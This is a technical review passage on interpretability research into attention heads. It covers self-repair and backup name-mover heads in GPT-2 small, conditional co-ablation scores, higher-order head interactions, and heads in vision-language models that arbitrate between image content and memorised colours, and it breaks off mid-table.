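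Whether ablating all eleven heads disrupts the behaviour depends on the threshold. The ablation reduces the logit difference of 2.57 by 1.30, or 50.6%, which barely passes a threshold of half and would fail one of 60%. If disruption meant that the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one on average, the ablation would fall well short. The remaining difference of 1.27 makes the right name about 3.6 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. The interaction is 0.63 whichever threshold is used.

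### Where the missing logits come from

Adding up the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference shows how much changes inside the model while its output stays nearly the same.

| Direct contribution | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits to the logit difference, but ablating them lowers it by only 0.28. Other components compensate for the remaining 2.24, and the documented backups account for only about half of that. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, whose net effect changes from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Wang and colleagues observed that the negative name movers weaken, which probably explains part of this change.

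*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair also occurs in other models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They expected ablation to lower the logit of the model's answer by at least the layer's direct effect, because losing the layer could also damage later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

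Part of the compensation came from later attention layers. In the paper's examples, layer 20 contributed substantially more after an earlier layer was ablated, which is why the phenomenon is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrows its heads. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer but lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

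Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundancy. But this experiment found self-repair in Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would also favour robustness.

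### Final normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in several model families, even for heads in a last layer with no attention or MLP layer after them. The final normalisation was responsible there. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up:

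$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Scaling up the existing logit by 2% adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

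Across many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication, because some tokens gave extreme percentages and they had to cap each one between 0 and 100. They also recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most. In one head they examined, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

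The same formula predicts that normalisation matters much less when the measure is a logit difference. A 2% rescaling adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but only 0.05 to a difference of 2.57. The co-ablation experiments used zero ablation, so they included a check for this problem, with the normalisation factors fixed at their intact values. With the factors fixed, the documented backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling can't explain most of it.

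Rushing and Nanda also studied a second mechanism, found earlier by McGrath and colleagues, in which late MLPs subtract less from a token's score when a head is ablated. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating it also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, and that these neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

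The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, there was no clear relationship between their direct effect and the damage from ablating them. An average such as the 0.28 for the name movers could therefore combine prompts where repair was nearly complete with prompts where it failed.

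### Do backup heads switch on?

Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also move names in ordinary text, although the word "backup" suggests that they act only when needed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can move names and that the earliest one usually does so first, which leaves less for later heads to do. In support, they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names.

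Ahmad and colleagues argue that backups respond in proportion to what is missing. In their account, a component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where λ is the strength of an earlier component's signal (1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone). If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the signal weakens, and they call the component a counterweight. An invented head with own = 0.20 and γ = −0.15 would contribute 0.05 in the intact model and 0.20 without the signal. It would look dormant in a single-head test even though nothing had switched on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach on the name task followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

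A full ablation gives only one point on this line, so it can't show whether the backups respond gradually or switch on at a threshold. The co-ablation experiments also reduced the name movers' output a quarter at a time and measured the extra damage from ablating a backup at each step. Averaged across the eight backups, this damage rose from 0.047 logits with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is almost exactly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. The average could still hide individual heads that switch on at different points, but there is no sign of a threshold shared by the whole group.

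Some of the repair comes from heads that suppress the answer less after the ablation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. After they ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 logits by suppressing it less, increased contributions from other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. Larger models in the Pythia family made up for a smaller share of comparable damage, so repair on this scale isn't universal.

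### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking at direct effects after a knockout. Conditional co-ablation turns this into a general score for how much more a head matters once a chosen "primary" group is gone. For the name task, the primary group is the three name movers, and each of the other 141 heads is a candidate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits for the whole vocabulary.
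2. Ablate the candidate alone. The change in the logits is its effect with the name movers present.
3. Ablate the three name movers and record the logits again. One such run serves all candidates.
4. Ablate the name movers and the candidate together. The change from step 3 is the candidate's effect with the name movers removed.
5. Convert both effects into sizes, and subtract the size from step 2 from the size from step 4.

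A candidate's effect is a list of changes, one per token in the vocabulary. Its size is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2$$

where $v_i$ is the change in token i's logit and $\bar v$ is the weighted mean. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts for nothing, because it doesn't change the model's predictions. The procedure averages this size over prompts. It needs 283 ablated runs for the 141 candidates.

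Before step 5 converts the effects into sizes, the difference between them is a sum of interaction terms. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: the candidate's interactions with each name mover, with each pair and with all three. The method measures the sum without having to separate the terms.

A short proof explains why the runs without the name movers are necessary. Let q be 1 when the primary group is present and 0 when it is gone, and suppose the logits are

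$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w$$

Here w is the contribution that supports the behaviour and $a_b$ is the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 when ablated. When the primary group is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the output with respect to $a_b$ is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation would give identical measurements, so no score based on them could distinguish it from the backup. When the primary group is ablated, ablating the backup as well removes all of w, while ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

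The proof covers a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups are easier to detect. The eight documented backups contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model, and they attend from the last word to the correct name much more than most heads do. Ranking heads by this attention alone, without any ablation, identifies the backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation. But a researcher has to know how name movers work to think of that test, whereas conditional co-ablation only requires knowing which heads are in the primary group.

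### How well the score finds the backups

The experimenters measured recovery of the backup heads by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An uninformative score gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect with name movers present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with name movers removed | 0.758 |
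| Conditional co-ablation (the difference) | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. Replacing outputs with their means instead of zeros gave 0.974, so the result doesn't depend on zero ablation. The best intact-model score is 0.815 in the paper's online abstract but 0.665 in the full text's tables, so anyone citing this comparison should check the version.

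The AUC of 0.941 is a rough estimate because only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The eight highest-ranked heads included four of these backups, and the top 20 included about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cutoff excluded.

The ranking depends on which heads are ablated, as it should if it detects replacements for those heads in particular. The experimenters tested whether ablating any three heads would push the same late heads up the ranking. They searched 5,000 random groups of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the model's output and average depth. Using these groups as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40, below chance.

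The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the same name movers. The experimenters therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five likely backups. They chose these heads based on where they attended, whether they copied names and how little they contributed directly. Conditional co-ablation recovered them with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single-head ablation. Three of the five were among the documented backups, so this check is only partly independent.

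### Freezing the backups

A high rank doesn't show whether a head changes its output when the name movers are ablated or was already producing output that later layers use after the ablation. To find out, the experimenters ablated the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at the last word to their values from the intact run. This preserved the backups' normal contribution but prevented them from responding to the loss.

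Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating them completely at this stage instead lowered it by 1.02, so slightly more than half of that drop comes from losing their response to the earlier ablation and the rest from losing what they contribute without it. This split is approximate because later components can respond to either intervention. The backups' direct contributions had grown by 1.11 logits, about twice the drop from freezing them, so other components probably compensated for the freezing.

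The experimenters also froze the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. This caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random groups of eight, although the random results varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.37). A large loss is not enough to identify backups, because freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method caused a loss of 1.36 logits, and none of those heads was a documented backup.

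Other checks were less favourable to the method. The experimenters ablated the name movers together with the top eight heads from the ranking, then did the same with the documented backups instead of the top eight. On a typical prompt, the two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart, not much closer than the 1.24 for random heads. The experimenters also froze candidate heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. Across three sentence templates, the average rank correlation between this measure and the co-ablation score was only 0.20. The score is much better at finding the documented backups than at predicting how much each head contributes to the repair.

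## Measuring how the heads of one circuit depend on each other

Conditional co-ablation measures the total of a head's interactions with the name movers, but not the individual interactions that make up that total. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured many of the circuit's interactions separately on 1,000 prompts from the name task. They used resample ablation at every position, taking the replacement outputs from a prompt with the same template but three unrelated names.

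### Splitting a joint effect into its interactions

With two heads, a single interaction accounts for everything the single-head effects leave unexplained. With three heads there are four interactions, one for each pair and one for the triple:

$$J(ABC) = e_A + e_B + e_C + I_{AB} + I_{AC} + I_{BC} + I_{ABC}$$

The pairwise terms are the ordinary two-head interactions, and the last term is whatever remains after the single heads and the pairs:

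$$I_{ABC} = J(ABC) - J(AB) - J(AC) - J(BC) + e_A + e_B + e_C$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. For a group S, with Y(R) the score when the heads in R are ablated,

$$J(S) = \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I_T, \qquad I_T = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

The proof is by counting. Each Y(R) appears once for every set T that contains R, with alternating signs, and these appearances cancel unless R is the whole group or the empty set. The result holds for any model and any measure, so no experiment could contradict it, but experiments are needed to find the sizes of the terms.

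Interactions among three or more heads are hard to interpret. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce a behaviour that scores 1. All the single effects and pairwise interactions are then 0, and the triple interaction is +1, so a researcher who ablated every pair would find no effect. Now suppose the three heads form a chain and the behaviour needs all of them. Each single effect is 1, each pairwise interaction is −1, and the triple interaction is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. A positive triple interaction is therefore not evidence that the heads back each other up, since it also appears when every head is necessary.

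The number of runs depends on how much of the decomposition a researcher wants:

| Heads in the group | Total interaction only | Every pair | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 26 | 28 | 352 | 67,108,864 |
| 144 | 146 | 10,441 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

For n heads, these take n + 2, 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 and 2ⁿ runs, each over the whole set of prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time took 2.9 seconds in total, on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every subset of the 26-head circuit would take about 16 days, and adding four more heads would make it 250 days. Ablating Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads one at a time took three minutes, so testing all pairs would take about a day and all triples about a year.

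### Ablating every head does less damage than ablating 26

A researcher can also treat a group of heads as one unit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the heads of GPT-2 small into two groups, the 26 in the circuit and the 118 others.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

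Ablating both groups together did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average (3.68 against 4.75) and on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating only the other group did 1.44 of damage, so the interaction between the groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51, or −2.52 using unrounded values. This is the sum of all interaction terms that include at least one head from each group.

Subtracting the rows shows that the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. If it is, ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model favour the correct name. If the circuit has already been ablated, removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

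When every head's output comes from a prompt with unrelated names, the outputs contain no information about which of the two original names is correct, so the logit difference should average about zero. Relative to that baseline, the intact model's logit difference is roughly 3.7, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. Ablating only the circuit would leave a difference of about one logit in favour of the wrong name. The other 118 heads still process the real prompt, where the wrong name occurs twice and the right one once, and some of them probably raise the logit of any name in the prompt.

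Ablating a group of heads can therefore do more damage than ablating every head in the model. On these prompts, the circuit accounts for 129% of the loss from ablating all heads, so a claim that some group "accounts for 80% of the behaviour" uses a scale that can go above 100%.

Even with just two components, ablating both can raise the loss less than ablating either one alone. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, zeroed rows of MLP weights in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Zeroing one row raised the model's loss by 287%, zeroing another raised it by 2.2%, and zeroing both raised it by only 2.1%. A bug that failed to restore the weights between runs could produce the same pattern, so they repeated the measurements with separately written code. They got identical values but don't propose a mechanism.

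### Heads that feed other heads

The circuit's four S-Inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, depend on nine earlier heads that help detect the repeat. Wang and colleagues classed these nine as duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each S-Inhibition head and each earlier head, 36 pairs in all. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

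The largest interaction is between S-Inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating them separately lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and 1.08, which adds up to 2.30, while ablating them together lowers it by 1.79. A joint effect smaller than the sum is what we would expect if the heads form a serial chain, although here the losses from the two single ablations overlap only partly.

If head 5.5 worked only through head 8.6, their interaction would be −1.08, cancelling head 5.5's entire effect. The measured interaction is −0.50, a little under half of that. The rest of head 5.5's signal seems to run through the other three S-Inhibition heads, since its interactions with all four add up to −1.01. Counting only these pairwise interactions, ablating all four would leave head 5.5 with an effect of 0.07.

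Pairwise interactions alone are not quite reliable, however. For induction head 6.9, the four interactions total −0.52, but ablating the head lowers performance by only 0.44. Either this head becomes slightly harmful once the S-Inhibition heads are ablated, or positive triple terms account for the difference, as in the invented chain. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the larger ablations.

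Comparing ablation with restoration shows how much a head depends on the rest of the model. Ablating head 5.5 lowers the score by 1.08 logits, but restoring its normal output in a run on the prompt with unrelated names raises it by only 0.02. That prompt doesn't contain the two names being scored, so a signal about which one to avoid doesn't help. For name mover 9.9, restoration has the larger effect. Ablating it lowers the score by 0.29 because other heads make up for it, while restoring it raises the score by 2.58 because its output already carries the right name.

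The interaction between a head and everything that runs alongside it is the restoration effect minus the ablation effect. This is −1.06 for head 5.5 and +2.28 for head 9.9. The paper uses opposite sign conventions for this quantity and for interactions between heads.

### Positive interactions without a backup

The S-Inhibition heads also interact with the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. All eight interactions are positive, up to +0.63, but the heads do not compensate for each other when ablated.

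Ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is already ablated. Head 10.7 depends on head 8.6 as an S-Inhibition head depends on an induction head, except that head 10.7's contribution is harmful. Ablating head 8.6 already removes half of that harm, so the sum of the two heads' separate effects counts the benefit of removing that half twice and comes out too low. Interpreting an interaction therefore also requires the signs of the single-head effects.

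Head 10.7 also changes from harmful to helpful once the name movers are ablated, as Wang and colleagues had noticed. Ablating it then lowers the logit difference by 0.27. A researcher who ranked heads in the intact model would put it last of 144 and misjudge its role in the ablated model.

### Backups that do not grow

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups. If these heads replace the name movers, each should matter more once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for each head. The second and third columns show how much ablating the backup lowers the logit difference.

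| Backup head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

Heads 10.10, 9.0 and 10.1 barely change, though they are three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues described as behaving like name movers. Head 11.2, which attends mainly to the subject and hurts performance in the intact model, changes the most.

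Part of the explanation is how heads came to be labelled as backups. Wang and colleagues' 2% cutoff applies to the size of a head's direct effect after the knockout, so a head can pass it even if that effect hasn't grown. A backup could also contribute more directly to the right name while later components contributed less, leaving its total effect unchanged.

The co-ablation experiments are harder to reconcile with this table, because their score measures growth, yet it ranked the eight backups highly, with an AUC of 0.941. Even if the other five backups had ranked above every non-backup, heads 10.10, 9.0 and 10.1 would have had to rank above 84% of the non-backups on average. A little growth might be enough if most heads show none.

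Resampling doesn't hide the growth of the group, so the type of ablation probably doesn't explain the difference from the co-ablation experiments, which replaced outputs with zeros rather than with outputs from another prompt. The eight interactions in the table average +0.13, compared with a rise of 0.06 logits per backup in the co-ablation experiments. Without head 11.2, the table's average is +0.07, close to the co-ablation figure.

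Other evidence also suggests that the choice of replacement value does not determine the result. The co-ablation ranking held up with means instead of zeros as the replacement values. *ObserverBench* (2026), which replaced outputs at the last word with averages from the same template, also reproduced the backup behaviour of the whole group. On a different task, where GPT-2 small must name a later year than the one in the prompt, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared mean with resample ablation on six pairs of MLPs. All six interactions kept their sign, and none changed by more than 0.05. A change of that size would hardly matter for head 11.2, but it is larger than the interactions of the three heads in question.

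The measure is a likelier cause. The co-ablation score squares the change in the model's whole output on each prompt and then averages the squares, so a larger change raises the score whatever its direction. The interactions in the table are averages of a signed quantity, so positive and negative values can cancel. For head 10.10, the published interval implies a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.26, around a mean of −0.02. Its importance therefore changes on many prompts when the name movers are ablated, rising on some and falling on others. The co-ablation score would also rise if a head began to promote both names equally, which would not change the logit difference.

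The two sets of experiments also used different prompts, so this remains a guess. Settling it would take only 52 runs on one set of prompts, to measure the eight heads with and without the name movers under zero, mean and resample ablation.

### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

The pairwise interactions so far were all measured with every other head intact. To check how much the rest of the group matters, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from the circuit and mean-ablated every subset of them. The ten were the three name movers, the four S-Inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. The researchers repeated the experiment on five sets of prompts.

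For each pair of heads, the other eight can be present or absent in 256 combinations. Aghilar and colleagues computed the pair's interaction in each combination and kept the most extreme value in each direction. They measure what heads contribute when added, so what they call "synergy" is a negative interaction when heads are ablated. The table uses the ablation sign and averages over the pairs of each kind.

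| Kind of pair | Pairs | Most negative | Most positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | −0.383 | +0.003 |
| Previous-token and induction | 1 | −0.282 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token and S-Inhibition | 4 | −0.266 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0 | +0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | −0.272 | +0.165 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | −0.200 | +0.039 |

The first three rows match the serial dependence that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, and show that it hardly ever reverses, whichever of the other heads are present. The duplicate-token and induction heads interact in the opposite direction just as consistently. Both detect the repeated name, so each partly replaces the other.

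The same two name movers can be superadditive when some of the other heads are present and subadditive when others are. The paper describes pairs within one role as mainly redundant, but its averages are larger in the opposite direction for both kinds of pair. Selecting the extremes of 256 values also inflates both columns, so the near-zero entries are the most reliable in the table.

The effect of restoring a single head also varies by context. Restoring S-Inhibition head 8.6 raised the logit difference in every context, by between 0.32 and 1.82. Restoring name mover 9.6 changed it by between −1.21 and +0.19. An ordinary single-head ablation measures the effect in only one of these 512 contexts.

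The enumeration is complete only for these ten heads. The other 134, including the backups and both negative name movers, stayed intact in every run, so they could compensate. Adding the eight backups would have raised the number of subsets from 1,024 to 262,144.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such relationships as logic gates. They work with connections between components instead of whole heads. Several senders feed one receiver, and the gate says how the receiver combines them:

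- In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all the senders are present.
- In an OR gate, any one sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up.

With two senders, these gates give the same interactions as the invented serial chain, backup pair and independent heads: −1, +1 and 0.

Searching for OR gates by ablating combinations quickly becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues avoid this by doing an ordinary search twice, once ablating connections in a normal run and once restoring them in a corrupted run. Ablation misses inputs to OR gates, and restoration misses inputs to AND gates. Connections found only by ablation are therefore classed as inputs to AND gates, those found only by restoration as inputs to OR gates, and those found by both as inputs to ADDER gates.

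To check the labels, they removed one or two random connections into the same receiver and measured how much the output of GPT-2 small changed on the name task, repeating this 30 times per receiver. At AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. At OR gates, removing one changed it little. At ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one. On this task and two others, removing a whole circuit found with both searches did more damage than removing an equally large one found by ablation alone.

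OR gates almost always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, and AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. This pattern fits the enumeration for S-Inhibition and induction heads, but not for duplicate-token and induction heads, which replace each other despite having different roles.

The sorting depends on the sizes chosen for the circuits that the two searches return, which must be comparable. If one search returns many more connections, some ADDER connections appear only in that search and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues assume the sizes should be equal. The proportions of the gates also changed with the search method, so they are weak evidence of how much of a model is redundant.

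Gates are a useful shorthand for the extreme cases, but measured interactions are usually partial. The interaction between heads 8.6 and 5.5, for example, is −0.50 out of a possible −1.08. The interaction between two name movers can also change sign depending on context. The negative name movers don't fit any of the three gates, because their harmful effect depends on other heads.

### Weaker interventions and unstable ratios

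The strength of an ablation affects interactions more than it affects single-head effects. Suppose an experimenter moves head A a fraction s of the way to its replacement value and head B a fraction t. If the score is a smooth function f(s, t), the interaction at full strength is

$$I = -\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\,\partial t}\; ds\, dt$$

When the mixed derivative is roughly constant, the interaction between two heads is roughly proportional to the product of the intervention strengths, s and t. Halving both strengths cuts the interaction to about a quarter, but each single-head effect only to about half. Weak interventions therefore make heads look more independent than strong ones do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a related prediction by moving one head at a time towards its value on the other prompt. For six heads with different roles, the interaction with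 the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The curvature can vary with ablation strength. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured two rows of MLP weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Zeroing them separately raised the loss by 0.022 and 0.006, and zeroing both raised it by 2.040, an interaction of +2.01. At half strength the interaction was +0.053. If the curvature were constant, the interaction at full strength would be four times that, or about 0.21, but the measured value was nearly ten times larger. They caution that full ablation can make a model fail in nonlinear ways, so the full-strength result may be less informative about normal operation.

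The choice of replacement prompt also affects how strong the interactions between heads appear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads once by ablation and once by restoration, which would give identical rankings if the heads did not interact. The rank correlation was 0.51 when the replacement prompt used unrelated names and 0.92 when it swapped the two original names. Two experiments that resample the same heads in the same model can therefore find very different amounts of interaction.

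When the summed effect is small, dividing by it can turn a small interaction into a large ratio, so the results aren't on a common scale. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in six medical language models, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B the summed effect was 7.628 and the interaction −1.806, a ratio of −0.24. In AFM-OpenMed the summed effect was 0.180 and the interaction +0.122, a ratio of +0.68. AFM-OpenMed's ratio is almost three times as large in magnitude, although its interaction is about one fifteenth the size.

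Small errors in the denominator make this worse. If the true summed effect in AFM-OpenMed were 0.13 or 0.23 and the joint effect stayed the same, the ratio would be 1.32 or 0.31. The same error of 0.05 would change AlphaMed-8B's ratio by about 0.005. Shreyas and colleagues measured each model only once, so they have no estimate of the error, and they sensibly base their conclusion about AlphaMed-8B on the difference rather than the ratio.

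Harmful heads can reverse the ratio's sign. In GPT-2 small, heads 8.6 and 10.7 have single effects of 1.214 and −1.249, which sum to −0.035. Their interaction is +0.630, so the ratio is −18. This looks like enormous subadditivity, but the pair's joint effect is larger than the sum. Reporting the interaction in logits, next to the joint and summed effects, avoids this problem.

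## Heads that decide between image and memory in vision-language models

The experiments on GPT-2 small measured damage in logits, but Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the flip rate in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They studied vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process these together with the text of a question. For example, given an image of a strawberry recoloured blue, a model should answer "red" from memory when asked what colour strawberries usually are, and "blue" from the image when asked what colour this strawberry is.

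The images come from Visual CounterFact, a dataset described in *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). Its creators chose objects with well-known colours and changed those colours. Lietzow and colleagues used 467 of these images and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the images on which it answered both questions correctly. That left 212 images for Qwen-VL 7B but only 73 for Qwen-VL 3B, so the results for Qwen-VL 3B cover 16% of the 467 images.

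### Selecting and ablating the heads

Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by activation patching. They ran a model on the same image with each question, copied one head's output at the last token from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the second run's answer towards the first's. Doing this in both directions gave each head two scores, which they combined by projecting them onto the first principal component, the line along which the heads' scores vary most.

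Heads more than two standard deviations from the mean on one side are called "promoting", because copying their output from the other run tends to make that run's answer more likely. Heads equally far out on the other side are called "suppressing", because copying their output makes that answer less likely. Together these make up 2.5–4.8% of each model's heads. The same threshold would select about 4.6% of values from any normal distribution, so the percentage mostly reflects the threshold, although Lietzow and colleagues take it as evidence that the circuit is sparse.

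They then set the outputs of all promoting heads to zero at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

| Model | Heads ablated | Images | Answers from memory flipped | Answers from the image flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
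| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues used the same images to select the heads and to test ablating them, but this probably made little difference. They repeated the selection five times per model, leaving out a different fifth of the images each time, and got exactly the same promoting group in 19 of the 25 repeats. In both PaliGemma models all five repeats agreed, so testing each group on the images left out would have given the same flip rates as in the table.

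### What the image answers control for

The last column controls for general damage. With 21 heads zeroed, Qwen-VL 7B kept 97.6% of its answers when asked to name the colour shown in the image, which suggests that the ablation did not break the model in general.

This doesn't establish that these particular heads matter. Suppose zeroing almost any large group of late heads moved the model 3 logits towards the colour in the image. Many answers from memory would flip, while answers from the image would only become more secure, as in the table. Zeroing random groups of late heads would test this, but Lietzow and colleagues report no such test in the main text or appendices.

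The only comparison is with the suppressing heads, whose ablation flipped 0.5–19.2% of answers from memory. Those groups are a poor substitute for random groups of heads because they are smaller (two heads against eight in PaliGemma 3B) and were selected for having the opposite effect.

Other work suggests that random groups would have flipped far fewer answers. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied similar conflicts and replaced the outputs of 20 random heads, matched by layer to the heads they were testing, with their means. In eight models, no random group flipped more than 11.1% of answers from memory, but in a ninth, Gemma-3-4B, one group flipped 21.6%. Although these experiments used mean ablation and mostly different models, and the prompts did not ask what is usually true, even the highest of these rates is far below 68–96%.

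In a related experiment, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked questions that contained a false premise, such as the presence of an object missing from the image, and zeroed the heads that pushed the model to accept it (*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*). In LLaVA-NeXT, this cut the share of answers that followed the premise from 44.4% to 22.4%. Zeroing five random groups of the same size left the rate close to its original level on held-out data, but the random heads came from anywhere in the model, not from the same layers as the heads they were compared with.

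The number of random groups an experiment needs depends on the intervention. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) stopped groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image. Their best group lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.126 more when the image showed the answer than when it did not. On this measure, 250 layer-matched random groups clustered tightly around zero, and groups built to cause general damage scored at most 0.025. When they instead forced heads to attend to one part of the image, individual random groups scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one would have been almost worthless.

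The contrast between memory and image also depends on how the heads were selected. Because Lietzow and colleagues changed the question and kept the image fixed, their method favours heads that respond to the question. In an appendix, they instead kept the question fixed and swapped the recoloured image for the original.

| Model | Answers from memory flipped | Answers from the image flipped |
|---|---|---|
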